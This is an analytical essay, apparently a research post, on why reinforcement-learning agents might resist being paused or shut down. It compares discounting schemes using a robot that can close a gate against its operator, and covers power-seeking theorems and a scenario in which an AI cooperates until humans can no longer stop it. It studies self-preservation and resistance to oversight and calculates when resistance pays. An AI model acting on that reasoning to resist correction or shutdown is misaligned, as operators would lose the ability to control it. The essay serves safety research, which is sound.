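These results apply to an agent whose reward includes no penalty for harming people or taking power from them. Saklakov represents an aligned agent by making C so large that the agent never benefits from resisting, which assumes the desired behaviour rather than explaining how to produce it.

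Saklakov also states that, for almost all reward functions, an agent without such a penalty has a positive incentive to take control. The agent with γ = 0.9 is a counterexample within the same model. Saklakov's claim relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues about how many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that knowing what happens under most possible value functions reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

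### What if resistance can fail?

In the model, an agent that tries to take control always succeeds. Suppose instead that it can fail, and that people shut it down immediately if it does. At γ = 0.99, the attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 51% when C is 0, or above 61% when C is 10. At γ = 0.999 and with C at 0, a 9% chance is enough. Making success less likely therefore deters a moderately patient agent much more than a very patient one, which has so much future reward at stake that it would accept poor odds.

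### What if the risk changes?

Saklakov also holds p constant, but people may respond to what they expect the agent to do. In a second part of the analysis, Saklakov argues that if an agent doesn't lose by taking control, people who know this will try to shut it down first. That would increase p and give the agent more reason to resist. If p rises from 1% to 10% at γ = 0.99, the largest loss worth accepting to resist rises from 48.7 to 89.8.

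The risk could also fall. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, replies to Saklakov with a scenario in which an AI system gradually builds its own industry away from Earth. At first the system needs tools and parts from Earth, so a conflict would cut off its supplies when it needed them most. As it comes to depend less on Earth, people become less able to shut it down. Early resistance would therefore harm the system more than in Saklakov's model, and would remove a risk that was going to decline anyway.

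Potapov gives no figures, but Saklakov's formulas can show the size of the effect. If p stays at 1% for fifty steps and then falls to zero, the most reward an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up to resist falls from 48.7 to 30.5. If p falls to zero after ten steps, the figure is 8.1. The effect depends on the risk falling before the agent can resist at little loss to itself. If the system no longer needed supplies from Earth but people could still shut it down, it would have both the motive and the means to resist.

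This way of avoiding conflict is also uncomfortable, because the system cooperates while it waits for people to lose the ability to stop it. Potapov does not claim that the scenario solves the problem of giving the system acceptable goals.

### What if the shutdown is only a pause?

The most important assumption here is that people never restart the agent. Suppose instead that at each step they pause it with probability p for k steps, during which it faces no further risk. The formula for complying still holds if p is multiplied by 1 − γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, a 1% risk of a ten-step pause is equivalent to about a 0.1% risk of permanent shutdown. If there is also a chance ε that the agent never resumes, the multiplier becomes the fraction from the start of this section.

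The largest cost worth paying to end the risk, with r at 1 and p at 1%, is then as follows:

| γ | Ten-step pauses that always end | Ten-step pauses with a 5% chance of never ending | Permanent shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | none | none |
| 0.99 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 48.7 |
| 0.999 | 89 | 372 | 908 |

Even pauses that always end give the patient agents a reason to take control, because control would free them from every future pause. But at γ = 0.999, a one-in-twenty chance of not resuming makes the agent willing to give up four times as much for that control. Always restarting such an agent would remove most of its reason to resist without making it any less patient.

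An agent that can watch similar machines may also learn how often their operators restart them, so its estimate of ε could depend on that record.

### A robot that leaves its pause button working

Heitzig and Potham reach a more reassuring result for their robot, which has pause and destroy buttons and values a person's power rather than its own reward. They measure that power in bits, and it rises by one bit each time the number of goals the person can reliably reach doubles. The person has y bits while the robot is running and x bits while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds one bit because the person can choose whether to use it.

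This bonus gives the robot a reason to leave the pause button working. Without it, any chance of being paused would reduce the person's power, and the robot would disable the button whenever it could do so without any downside. An ordinary reward-maximising robot has no such bonus.

Suppose the robot expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step. When x and y are large, the proof gives this approximate condition for preferring a working pause button to having no working buttons:

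pγ(y − x) < 1

The person gains one bit from the button but loses y − x bits whenever the robot is paused. In the paper's simulation, y is 100, x is 90 and γ is 0.99, while the chances of being paused (p) and of being destroyed vary. As long as the chance of being destroyed is not negligible, the robot enables only the pause button when p is below about 1/11, and refuses even a pause when p is higher. This limit falls if the person depends on the robot more. For example, it is about 2% when y − x is 50 bits instead of 10.

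Patience hardly affects this limit, which stays between 10% and 11% for a 10-bit gap as γ goes from 0.9 to 0.999. It affects the destroy button much more. By the same approximations, if pauses are rare, the robot will enable both buttons only if the chance of being destroyed at each step is below about 1% at γ = 0.9, 0.1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.01% at γ = 0.999. A more patient robot gives more weight to the help that the person would permanently lose.

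However, the pauses in this model are very short. The proof's formulas imply that a paused robot stays paused for another step with probability p, so most pauses last a single step when p is small. If the person instead had a 10% chance of restarting the robot at each step, pauses would last ten steps on average, and the limit on p in the simulated case would fall from about 9% to about 1%.

The proof is also inconsistent with the objective defined earlier in the paper, which affects its figures. It scores y bits of power as −y^α, where α is a negative number set by the designer, but the objective implies a score of −2^(αy). The first formula is correct if y counts goals instead of bits, as in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. With α = −1 and a gap of 10 bits, the second formula lowers the limit on p from about 9% to about 0.1%, even for one-step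 pauses. The robot would still be more willing to accept a pause than destruction, but it would keep the pause button working only for someone who hardly ever used it or who could manage nearly as well without the robot.

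## An agent that does not discount

As γ approaches 1, a robot that earns a stream of rewards loses close to 10r from a ten-step pause, and a robot working towards a single prize loses close to nothing. These limits alone do not determine how an agent that does not discount would behave. If every reward has full weight, a never-ending stream has an infinite total with or without a pause, so the agent needs another way to compare streams. Jonsson (2017), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*, sets out several and shows that they can disagree about the same choice.

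The pause in this section starts immediately and lasts ten steps. The robot uses the calendar clock, so each idle step counts as a step without reward.

### Long-run average reward

The most common choice is the average reward per step over an unlimited future, which researchers call the *gain* of a policy:

gain = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T₋₁ ]

If a robot earns r at every working step and nothing while paused, a ten-step pause reduces its average reward over the first T steps from r to r − 10r/T. The average is 0.9r after a hundred steps and 0.999r after ten thousand. It approaches r as T grows, so the pause does not lower the robot's long-run average reward.

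This does not reliably help the operator, because the robot is also indifferent to giving up reward to resist. Suppose that it loses 1,000r by closing the gate. Its average over the first T steps is then about r − 1,000r/T, which also tends to r. As Jonsson notes, the standard criticism of average reward is that it ignores improvements in any finite number of steps. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer closing the gate or leaving it open, whatever finite amount of reward it gives up by closing it. What it does may depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which its program lists the available actions.

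The robot's indifference also depends on the pause being certain to end. If there is a 5% chance that the robot never resumes, its expected average falls to 0.95r. No finite loss of reward can lower the average that much, so the robot would accept any such loss to avoid the pause. The same is true if the chance is one in a million.

### Pauses that keep recurring

A robot that is indifferent to one pause may still object to a schedule of them. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, proves that if rewards alternate between runs of ones and runs of zeros, and the share of ones settles to a fixed value, the long-run average reward equals that share. A robot that repeatedly works for ninety steps and then pauses for ten, earning r per working step and nothing while paused, therefore averages 0.9r. It would give up any one-off amount of reward to end the schedule, or up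 to 0.1r at every step forever.

This gives the robot a reason to disable the pause button permanently, but no reason to avoid any particular pause. An operator who tests it with a single pause could easily miss the problem.

Pauses that become rarer have no effect on the average, even if they keep happening. If each working run is twice as long as the one before, with a ten-step pause in between, the robot's total loss of reward grows without limit, but it still averages r. The average may also not exist. In one of Hutter's examples, runs of ones and zeros alternate, and each run is twice as long as the one before it, so the running average swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

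### Total reward up to a deadline

If the robot's work ends on a known date, it can add up its rewards until then. A robot that earns r per step loses 10r from a ten-step pause, or 6r if only six steps remain.

If there is a single prize, the robot loses nothing from the pause if it can still fill the lorry in time, and loses the whole 100 if it can't.

If a new lorry arrives every twenty steps, the robot fills at most one fewer because of the pause. It would have filled them at steps 20, 40 and 60, but now fills them at steps 30, 50 and 70. It loses 100 if the deadline falls at step 45 and nothing if it falls at step 55. If every deadline is equally likely, the average loss is 50.

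Hutter points out that an agent's lifetime is often unknown, because people decide how long to run a system based on how well it does. One workaround is a moving horizon, in which the agent always adds up rewards over the same number of future steps. This can make it change its mind later. Suppose the robot looks twenty-five steps ahead and the lorry is twenty steps from full. A ten-step pause would push the prize beyond that horizon, so the robot would give up as much as 100, the prize's full value, to avoid the pause. Yet if it were paused, the lorry would again be twenty steps from full when the pause ended, and the robot would go on to fill it and collect the prize.

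### A prize with no deadline

A robot whose only goal is to fill one lorry, with no deadline, maximises the probability of ever reaching a target state. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) calls this a reachability objective. A pause that is sure to end does not change that probability, so the robot loses nothing by being paused. A shutdown reduces the probability to zero, and a 5% risk of never resuming reduces it by 5% of its value.

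This indifference should reassure the operator only if the robot also counts the reward it would give up by closing the gate. If it adds up all its rewards, it will leave the gate open, because closing it would reduce its total from 100 to 99. If it counts only whether it ever fills the lorry, the lost reward doesn't matter to it, and its choice is as arbitrary as that of the average-reward robot.

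Indifference to delay can also make an agent wait too long. Hutter describes an agent that can collect a single reward, worth (k − 1)/k, at any step k. Waiting another step always increases the reward slightly, so the agent never collects it and ends up with nothing. A robot like this would want an inspection to continue as long as each further step improved its work even slightly, long after an exponential discounter would have wanted to return to work.

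Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study a way to make such an agent care about speed. They say that one strategy overtakes another if, from some step onwards, it always has the higher probability of having already reached the target. This criterion makes no difference if the robot is certain to fill the lorry at step 20 without the pause and at step 30 with it, because the two probabilities are equal from step 30 onwards. But suppose the robot has a 5% chance of finishing at each working step. By step 100, it has a 99.4% chance of having finished without the pause and 99.0% with it, and the first probability remains higher at every later step.

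This robot would spend up to nine steps barricading the gate to avoid a ten-step pause, but it would not accept even a tiny reduction in its chance of ever finishing. A strategy with the best possible chance of eventual success, however slow, overtakes every strategy with a lower chance.

### Comparing running totals

The same idea works for streams. The *overtaking criterion* compares the total reward that two policies have earned over time and ranks higher the one whose total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. A ten-step pause leaves a stream-earning robot 10r behind where it would have been, and it never catches up. If the robot gives up 9r to close the gate, it ends up r ahead of where the pause would have left it, but if it gives up 11r, it ends up r behind. The most it would give up is therefore 10r, the same as the limit for an exponential discounter.

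The criterion doesn't always give an answer. Suppose a new lorry arrives every twenty steps and closing the gate lowers the robot's total by 30. The robot that closes the gate is alternately 70 ahead and 30 behind, for ten steps at a time, forever, so neither total stays ahead. Jonsson uses a smaller example of this kind to argue that average reward distinguishes between too few policies, while overtaking is so strict that there may be no optimal policy.

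One remedy is to average the gap between the running totals. In the lorry example, the unpaused robot's lead alternates between 100 and 0 before subtracting the reward lost to the gate, so the robot would give up as much as 50 to avoid the pause. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) compares discounted totals as the discount factor approaches 1, which gives the same figure. The paper is about the welfare of successive generations, but the mathematics is the same. Its *compensation principle* holds that a single reward equal to a stream's average exactly makes up for postponing the stream by one step. The lorries bring in 5 per step on average, so a reward of 50 makes up for a ten-step delay.

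The reason is easiest to see with a longer delay. If the robot starts twenty steps late, it is one full lorry behind and nothing else changes, so it loses 100, or 5 per step of delay.

Jonsson and Voorneveld also show that, for a stream that eventually repeats, no other amount can be right if the agent meets four conditions:

- It prefers more reward at any step, other things being equal.
- It doesn't care which of two steps brings which reward.
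- Adding the same rewards to two futures doesn't change which it prefers.
- Putting the same reward in front of two futures doesn't change which it prefers either.

An agent that treats all dates alike in this way can't be indifferent to a pause in a stream with a positive average. The average-reward agent is indifferent only because it violates the first condition.

The table shows how much each objective counts as lost when the robot stops.

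| Objective | Payoff | Ten-step pause | Pause with a 5% chance of never ending | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | Stream of r | 0 | 0.05r per step, forever | r per step, forever |
| Total over the next 1,000 steps | Stream of r | 10r | 59.5r | 1,000r |
| Total with no deadline | Prize of 100 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Running totals | Stream of r | 10r | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

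### Bias and Blackwell optimality

Researchers who work with average reward often add a second criterion to break ties. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains the need for one: two policies with the same gain can earn quite different rewards before they settle into their long-run pattern. The *bias* of a policy measures this difference by adding up how far each reward lies above or below the gain:

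bias = limit, as T grows, of E[ (r₀ − gain) + (r₁ − gain) + … + (r_T₋₁ − gain) ]

A robot that earns a stream of rewards has a bias of zero if it works without interruption. During a ten-step pause, it earns zero instead of the average r at each step, so its bias is −10r. If it gives up C in reward to close the gate, its bias is −C. A *bias-optimal* agent maximises its gain first and uses bias to break ties, so it closes the gate only if C is less than 10r. Unlike average reward alone, bias gives the agent a reason to avoid the pause and a reason to limit how much reward it gives up to do so.

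Bias doesn't break the tie for a single prize, because the robot's gain is zero and its bias is 100 whether it fills the lorry at step 20 or step 30. *Blackwell optimality* is stricter and requires a policy to be optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Filling the lorry earlier is worth more at any γ below 1, so a Blackwell-optimal robot would keep the operator out if it could do so without losing any reward. But the loss from the delay shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so this robot would not give up any fixed amount of reward, however small, to avoid the pause.

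The two criteria belong to one series. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) defines higher-order biases, each of which breaks ties between policies with the same gain and lower-order biases. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at every order, and at least one exists in any decision process with finitely many states and actions. The lorry's delay first matters at the order just after the ordinary bias, where the loss is roughly 10 × 100 × (1 − γ).

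Choosing a large γ doesn't necessarily make a robot Blackwell-optimal. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, notes that there are few explicit bounds on how large γ has to be. In the lorry example, the threshold depends on how much reward the robot loses by closing the gate. If it loses 1, it will leave the gate open when γ is above about 0.999. If it loses only 0.01, γ has to be above about 0.99999.

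### Agents with unknown goals

All these calculations assume that the agent's rewards are known. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead ask what optimal agents tend to do across many possible reward functions. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V* is the value of the best policy for R, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward for its current state. The factor in front converts a total into an amount per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

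Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose which of two states to stay in, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward. Suppose there are three states in which an agent could remain forever, and one of them is being switched off. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of them. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour ending up somewhere else as favour remaining in a given state, as long as the agent has another state it could remain in. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so to end up elsewhere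 it has to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

This reasoning doesn't extend to a pause that is sure to end. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot idling in the centre of a room. Their theorem implies that such robots tend not to stay in that spot forever, but it doesn't imply that they avoid passing through it. A paused robot that is sure to restart is likewise only passing through the paused state.

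In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) concludes more broadly that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with people's. For an agent that maximises average reward, the shutdown theorem supports this conclusion only if the correction ends the agent's pursuit of its old goal, as scrapping the robot or rewriting its goal would. The theorem does not support it if the operator just stops the robot, cleans a sensor and restarts it.

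### Can a pause take away much power?

Another of Turner and colleagues' results seems to show that patient agents have little to lose from a pause. Suppose that an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference in power is at most 0.01. If "running" and "paused" were two such states, a patient agent would have almost the same power in both.

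But POWER is an amount per step. In terms of total value, the bound allows a difference of γ(c − b), which is nearly the whole range of rewards for one step when γ is close to 1. The difference in POWER shrinks as γ rises for the same reason that a ten-step pause has no effect on a long-run average.

The result also requires the agent to be able to make both moves itself. A robot that can switch itself back on meets this condition, but one that has to wait for its operator does not. Adapting an intermediate step in the proof gives a bound for the second robot. If the operator always restarts it after k steps, the pause reduces its POWER by at most (c − b)(1 − γᵏ). If the operator restarts it with probability q at each step, the reduction is at most (c − b)(1 − γ)/(1 − (1 − q)γ). Apart from the factor c − b, these bounds are the fractions that gave an exponential discounter's loss from a pause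 relative to its loss from a shutdown.

Both limits approach zero as γ approaches 1. But if the operator never restarts the robot, q is zero and the second limit is c − b at every γ, which allows the largest possible loss. How much power the robot loses therefore depends on what the operator does, and the original result includes no assumption about that.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking power

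Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that avoiding shutdown does not imply disempowering people. In the theorems, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve whatever goals it has, which could include saving whales. The agent might also keep its options open without reducing other people's options.

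This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it does not affect the results about shutdown. The lorry robot can prevent a shutdown by closing a gate, without taking control of anything else, and that is already a serious problem for an operator who needs to stop it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* supports its objection to counting reward functions by comparing an agent that would accept shutdown to a person who helps an old lady across the street. There are many ways to wrong her, including robbery, blackmail and murder, so most rearrangements of the person's values would favour a crime. That doesn't make the person likely to commit one, because upbringing and learning do not assign values at random. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent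 agents would seek power, since the theorems cover only optimal policies and trained agents are rarely optimal.

The count also depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this, designers could prevent the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. Alternatively, we could say that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, even when shutdown is modelled as a single state.

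Dreamland weakens the theorems as predictions about agents whose goals are unknown, but it makes no difference for a robot known to want a full lorry. The lorry would never be filled if the robot entered Dreamland, so the robot would give up as much to avoid Dreamland as to avoid the scrapyard.

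## A hyperbolic discounter that does not foresee its own change of mind

An exponential discounter that agrees to a pause a week ahead will still agree when the operator arrives, unless it learns something new. A hyperbolic discounter may agree a week ahead and then close the gate when the operator arrives, even though it has learned nothing new. A *naive* hyperbolic discounter does not predict this change, because it plans as if its present preferences will last.

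### Where the weights come from

Economists trace the problem to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). As Ainslie notes in *Specious Reward* (1975), Strotz observed that a person's preferences can change as time passes, even without new information. Strotz distinguishes two reasons a person might give a future pleasure a certain weight. Someone may look forward to champagne on September 26 according to how far away the date is, or because it is their birthday. Only the weight based on distance in time changes as the date approaches.

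The hyperbolic formula came from experiments on animals. Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, reports that pigeons divided their pecks between two sources of food in inverse proportion to the average delay at each. Ainslie extended this pattern to single rewards with a known delay, and James Mazur later gave the function its most cited form, 1/(1 + κt). The constant κ is the earlier k, renamed because k now stands for the length of a pause.

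People show the same pattern in some experiments. In one that Ainslie describes, students listening to an irritating noise preferred a short break immediately to a longer one later. When the experimenters added 15 seconds to the wait before both breaks, the students preferred the longer one. Ainslie acknowledges that researchers using some other methods find no hyperbolic discounting.

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses a simpler version called *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, with these weights for delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps:

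1, βδ, βδ², βδ³

Here δ works like γ, and β, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of every step after the present one. Laibson took the weights from a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak of how much one generation cares about the next. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, most behavioural economists adopted this version largely because it is almost as easy to work with as exponential discounting. In a 2010 lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson gives rough discount rates of 50% for the first step and 5% for each later one, so βδ is about 0.5 and δ about 0.95.

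With those numbers, a reward of r at every step forever is worth 11r. With weights of 1/(1 + κt), the same stream has no finite value. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, write the objective of an artificial general intelligence as an infinite sum with weights 1/(1 + t), which also diverges if the agent's rewards stay constant. Their main example avoids this problem by using single payments, and the calculations below use prizes for the same reason.

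### Testing for time consistency

An agent is *time-consistent* if the relative weight it gives any two fixed dates stays the same as they approach. An exponential discounter always gives Wednesday γ times the weight of Tuesday, whether it compares them on Monday or a month earlier. On Monday, a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 per day gives Wednesday two-thirds the weight of Tuesday (1/3 against 1/2), but on Tuesday it gives Wednesday only half the weight (1/2 against 1).

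Strotz proves that when weights depend on distance in time, an agent always keeps to its earlier plans only if it discounts at a constant rate. An agent that does not discount also meets this condition, since its rate is always zero.

Failing the test matters only if the options are close enough in value for the change in weights to reverse the agent's choice. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an agent with these weights that will choose on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. The lorry robot faces the same choice if it is due to finish on Tuesday for a prize of 16 and its operator wants to pause it for a day to correct its loading program. The correction would let it finish on Wednesday for a prize of 30.

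| Day on which the robot compares the options | No pause: 16 on Tuesday | Pause: 30 on Wednesday | Price of avoiding the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Tuesday | 16 | 15 | 1 |

On Monday the robot would give up as much as 2 to get the correction. It would also accept up to a 20% chance that the operator never restarts it. On Tuesday it would give up as much as 1 to avoid a pause that is certain to end.

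An exponential discounter favours the pause on both days if γ is above 16/30, or about 0.53, and on neither day if γ is lower. With γ = 0.5, it values refusing at 8 and the pause at 7.5 on Monday, and at 16 and 15 on Tuesday, so it would have refused from the start. A quasi-hyperbolic robot with Laibson's figures switches like the hyperbolic one. It values refusing at 8 and the pause at 14.25 on Monday, and at 16 and 15 on Tuesday.

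All of this assumes that the robot measures delay by the calendar clock. If it counted only its own steps, the day it spent paused would add no delay, so it would prefer 30 to 16 on both days.

### Consent and notice

The robot's agreement on Monday is sincere, since it would give up reward to have the pause. But it will resist on Tuesday, even if the operator is relying on that agreement. Neither asking for consent well in advance nor testing only how the robot responds to distant pauses can therefore show whether it will let itself be paused.

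Asking the robot on Monday about both a pause that day and a pause next month gives more information, but it doesn't establish that the robot will change its mind. *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* points out that a reversal happens over time, whereas answers given on one day record preferences at only one moment. The robot might refuse today's pause because today's lorry has a deadline and next month's does not. To test for a change of mind, the operator has to offer the robot the same pause twice, once in advance and once when the pause is about to begin.

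How much the robot would give up depends on how far away the pause is. Suppose a ten-step pause will begin when the lorry is one step from full, the prize is 100, and the pause brings no improvement. The hyperbolic robot has κ = 1/9, so it discounts the first step of delay by the same factor as the exponential robot with γ = 0.9.

| Steps until the pause | Hyperbolic: most it would give up now | Exponential: most it would give up now | Hyperbolic: most it would plan to give up when the pause begins | Exponential: most it would plan to give up when the pause begins |
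|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 20.4 | 31.7 | 58.6 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 14.0 | 58.6 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.002 | 8.3 | 58.6 |

Both robots would give up less now to avoid a distant pause than a near one, because the lorry is also further away. The last two columns remove this effect by showing what each robot would plan to give up once the pause begins. If closing the gate then would lose the robot 20, the exponential robot plans to close it and does. A hundred steps ahead, the hyperbolic robot plans to leave the gate open, but when the time comes it closes the gate. So the hyperbolic robot can change its mind about resisting even when it never wanted the pause.

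Advance notice affects the robot's attitude to a shutdown differently. If the operator were going to scrap the robot one step before the lorry was full, the robot would give up as much as 90 at that moment to prevent this. Judging a hundred steps earlier, it would be willing to give up as much as 99 at that same moment. The hyperbolic robot therefore behaves like a very patient one when the interruption is far off. It then counts the ten-step pause as less than a tenth as bad as a shutdown, compared with half as bad when the interruption is imminent.

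If the pause did improve the robot's work, whether the robot wanted it could depend on the amount of notice. Suppose the operator's check would raise the prize from 100 to 120. The hyperbolic robot favours the check if the check is more than forty steps away and opposes it if it is closer. The exponential robot with γ = 0.9 opposes it at any distance, because the prize would have to nearly triple to make up for ten steps of delay.

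These reversals towards resistance depend on the prize being close when the pause begins. If the lorry were still twenty steps from full at that point, the hyperbolic robot would have planned, ten steps earlier, to give up as much as 9.9 to resist. When the pause began it would give up at most 8.0, so it might put off resisting instead.

### A planner that starts again at every step

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a formal model of naive planning. The agent values an action a in state s, at a delay of d steps from now, as

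EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + κd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

U is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to choose there. To predict a′, a naive agent assumes it will still measure delays from the present, so it evaluates the next choice at delay d + 1. A sophisticated agent evaluates that choice at delay 0, because the next step will be the present when it arrives. Both agents set d to 0 when they act.

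On Monday, the naive lorry robot evaluates Tuesday's choice with Monday's weights of 1/2 and 1/3, so it expects to accept the pause. On Tuesday it makes a new plan with weights of 1 and 1/2, and refuses. In *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors*, Marín-Solano and Navas (2009) use the same method to calculate a naive investor's behaviour. They solve a new planning problem for every moment and keep only the first instant of each solution. The investor's actions over a year may match none of the plans it made that year.

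Evans and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat. At first she prefers the Vegetarian Cafe, and she takes the shortest route to it, which passes a Donut Store. Once she is next to the store, the donuts are immediate, and she goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to another branch that was closer to where she started.

The robot's failure to foresee its change of mind helps the operator in one way. Suppose the robot's gate takes a day to close. To keep the operator out on Tuesday, the robot would have to start closing it on Monday, when it still favours the pause and expects to keep favouring it. When it changes its mind on Tuesday, it no longer has time to close the gate. A naive robot that favours the pause beforehand can therefore resist only by means that work at short notice. This protection is weaker if the pause brings no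 benefit, because the robot then opposes it on Monday too.

### What past behaviour reveals

An operator who knew only that the robot had refused every pause on the day might conclude that it was consistently impatient, with γ below 0.53 in the Monday and Tuesday example. The operator would then correctly predict the robot's next refusal on the day, but would also expect it to refuse a pause offered a day earlier, which a hyperbolic discounter would accept.

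Evans and colleagues built a program to avoid this kind of mistake. It calculates how likely each of many possible agents is to have produced the observed behaviour. These agents differ in their preferences, beliefs, discount rates and levels of randomness. The researchers gave the program three of an agent's trips, two ending at the Donut Store and one at the Vegetarian Cafe. On the trip to the cafe, the agent took a longer route that avoided the Donut Store. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, even though the agent had chosen donuts more often. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as random error.

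Evans and colleagues also showed the trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so opinion could have been evenly split, and the result is weak evidence that people reason as the program does. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about Alice's earlier choices were more likely to explain her route by a false belief or a preference for that Donut Store than by temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains the route only if the cafe is better than the donuts by a fairly narrow margin.

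A refusal by the lorry robot on the day would be just as ambiguous. The robot might have changed its mind, or it might wrongly believe the operator plans to scrap it. A record of whether it tried to prevent the same pause when it had an earlier chance would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Are such preferences irrational?

One argument that time-inconsistent preferences are irrational is that other people can exploit an agent that has them. On Monday, the operator could take 1.5 from the robot in return for scheduling the pause, and on Tuesday take another 0.5 for cancelling it. The robot would end up with the prize of 16 it was going to get anyway, minus what it had given up.

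In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), Laibson gives a fuller example of such a *money pump*. A naive agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days. On the first day a trader offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead, and the agent accepts because it plans to spread its consumption evenly over the last two days. On the second day it wants to consume more that day, so it trades its remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. It ends up consuming less on every day than if it had never traded.

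Laibson shows that a money pump fails against a sophisticated agent. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, also prove that competition between traders prevents money pumps even when consumers are naive. Whether an agent is vulnerable therefore depends on the market as well as on its preferences. Competition would give a robot little protection, though, if only one operator could pause it.

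Miller and Yampolskiy argue that time-inconsistent preferences are rational by economists' usual definition, which requires an agent to rank all its options without cycles and choose the one it ranks highest. The robot does this on Monday and again on Tuesday. Its two rankings conflict, but two people's rankings might also conflict without either person being irrational. Miller and Yampolskiy add that Paul Samuelson, who introduced exponential discounting, called its assumptions arbitrary.

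This is a better defense of the robot's preferences than of its planning. Strotz also finds "nothing patently irrational" in someone whose preferences conflict over time, but adds that a rational person must take the conflict into account, which a naive robot doesn't do. On this view, the naive robot's mistake is its false prediction on Monday, and a sophisticated robot with the same weights would make no mistake.

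Philosophers and economists have also questioned whether exponential discounting should be the rational standard. Callender (2018), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, builds what he considers the best case for it, rejects that case as deeply flawed, and concludes that other ways of discounting are often rational. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a truly forward-looking agent is necessarily time-inconsistent, because it cares about its overall well-being at each future date, including how it will then feel about its own future.

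In *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene accepts Callender's argument only if discounting is rational in the first place. Greene thinks it isn't, and anyone who agrees would fault the exponential robot with γ = 0.9 as well as the hyperbolic one.

If time-inconsistent preferences are not irrational, making an AI system more rational will not necessarily remove them. Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that a system whose goals emerge unpredictably from its code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most possible discount functions are. This argument is weaker because training does not pick discount functions at random. For the same reason, counting reward functions is a poor way to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers to give a system time-consistent preferences if they can choose.

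An operator whose robot already has inconsistent preferences must decide which to respect. Strotz compares a person over time to a series of different individuals, and doubts that any one of them has the authority to speak for the rest. In practice, he suggests trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as they concern dates that aren't close. By that standard the operator should follow the robot's Monday preferences, but on Tuesday the robot will still have a reason to close the gate.

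## A hyperbolic discounter that foresees its change of mind and can bind itself

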